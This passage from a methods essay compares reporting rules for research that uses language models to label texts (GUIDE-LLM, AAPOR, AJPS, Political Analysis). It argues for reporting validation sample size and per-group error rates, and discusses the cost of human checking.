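Several groups have written rules for research of this kind. Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist, GUIDE-LLM, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026 and has 14 items, each of which received more than two-thirds of the votes from 80 experts. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) applies to the association's members, many of whom run polls. The *AJPS AI Policy*, updated in August 2026, applies to authors who submit to the American Journal of Political Science. The replication rules of Political Analysis (2025) don't mention language models.

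| | Prompt | Model version | Human check of the output | Errors by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feuerriegel and colleagues | Exact text | Exact version and date | Describe it | Optional item on bias |
| AAPOR | Instructions and coding rules | Platform and parameters | Describe it, or disclose that it is unknown | No |
| American Journal of Political Science | No | When available | State the degree of oversight | No |
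| Political Analysis | As part of the code | Software versions | No | No |

Researchers could follow all these rules without a useful validation sample. Feuerriegel and colleagues deliberately set no protocol or threshold, because standards are still developing and some uses, such as literature searches, don't suit a full manual check. A study that checked 50 of 68,000 posts could therefore complete the checklist honestly, though readers would learn how many posts it checked.

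In the expert vote on the GUIDE-LLM checklist, human validation got 85% support. Training leakage got 56%, possible bias 60% and comparison with other models or methods 49%, so these three items became optional. Several experts said informally that they had voted for items that apply to most studies, which is a reasonable way to keep a checklist short. But the bias item should be compulsory for studies that compare groups, and the leakage item for studies that test forecasts.

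AAPOR is strictest on simulated respondents. Its members may not call them participants or describe the resulting data as a poll or survey, and must tell readers when a sample mixes real and generated answers. Its rules on labelling texts are more specific for human coders than for models. Members must report the number of human coders and any measure of agreement between them, but when a model does the coding, they must describe how the output was validated and need not report any particular figure.

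The American Journal of Political Science can reject a paper for not disclosing AI use. Its policy holds authors responsible for accuracy but doesn't specify what evidence they must provide. *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) describes sharp divisions among political scientists, some of whom welcome AI at almost every stage of research while others oppose nearly all uses beyond copyediting. Disclosure is probably the most that both groups would accept for now.

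The journal Political Analysis requires authors to supply the instructions they gave to human coders and the coders' original responses. The journal could easily extend this rule to prompts and raw model output. It also tells authors to set random seeds, which makes their own simulations repeatable but doesn't prevent a company from changing its model.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes a framework covering the choice of task, model and prompt as well as evaluation and reporting. Osorio's *Introducing TTAMRE* presents standards to political scientists. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how to establish that a model has succeeded or failed at a research task. Journals probably don't need another checklist, but they could improve the existing ones considerably by requiring researchers to report the size of the validation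 sample, how they drew it, and the error rate, with its uncertainty interval, for each group in the main comparison.

### Cost, human error and newer models

Checking a sample by hand can be inexpensive. In the newspaper example, the researcher read 400 reports. If each takes two minutes and two people read all of them, the work takes about 27 hours and costs $400 at $15 an hour. Having one person read all 10,000 reports would take 333 hours and cost $5,000. Specialists charge far more, and long documents take longer, so some projects can't afford a large sample. They can still study fewer texts and label them all by hand, which held down false positives in the audit by Baumann and colleagues. *A Methodological Guide* notes that this can be cheaper for small projects anyway, because using a model also takes time to learn the tools and revise prompts.

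A better objection is that human labels are no more accurate than a model's. ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers in 2023, and some published reference labels are clearly bad. But this is a reason to make better reference labels, by having two or more trained readers label each text and reporting a measure of their agreement. For six of the tasks that Desai and colleagues studied, the researchers didn't report such a measure. Even a model that is as accurate as human readers can bias a result, depending on which texts it mislabels. This is how the false gap between the newspapers arose. If the model really is as good as the readers, a researcher can show this with a validation sample.

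Newer models still need checking, though some people expect otherwise. *Newer, Larger, Better?* (Balluff, Ho and colleagues) criticises the unreflective adoption of language models in communication research. Uneven progress on labelling tasks since 2023 supports this caution, because without reference labels nobody could have known which tasks would improve.

Once researchers have labeled a good validation sample, they can also test every new model release on it for a few dollars. But if they use the sample to choose among many models, the best score will tend to overstate that model's accuracy. For example, if 20 models are all 90% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 94% on 200 texts by luck. The final estimate should therefore come from a fresh set of texts.

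Better models also make each checked text more informative. If only 1% of the labels were wrong in each newspaper, the same 400 checked reports would give the corrected gap a standard error of about 1 point instead of 3.1. The researcher could detect a real difference of 3 points, which would have been too small to detect with the older model.
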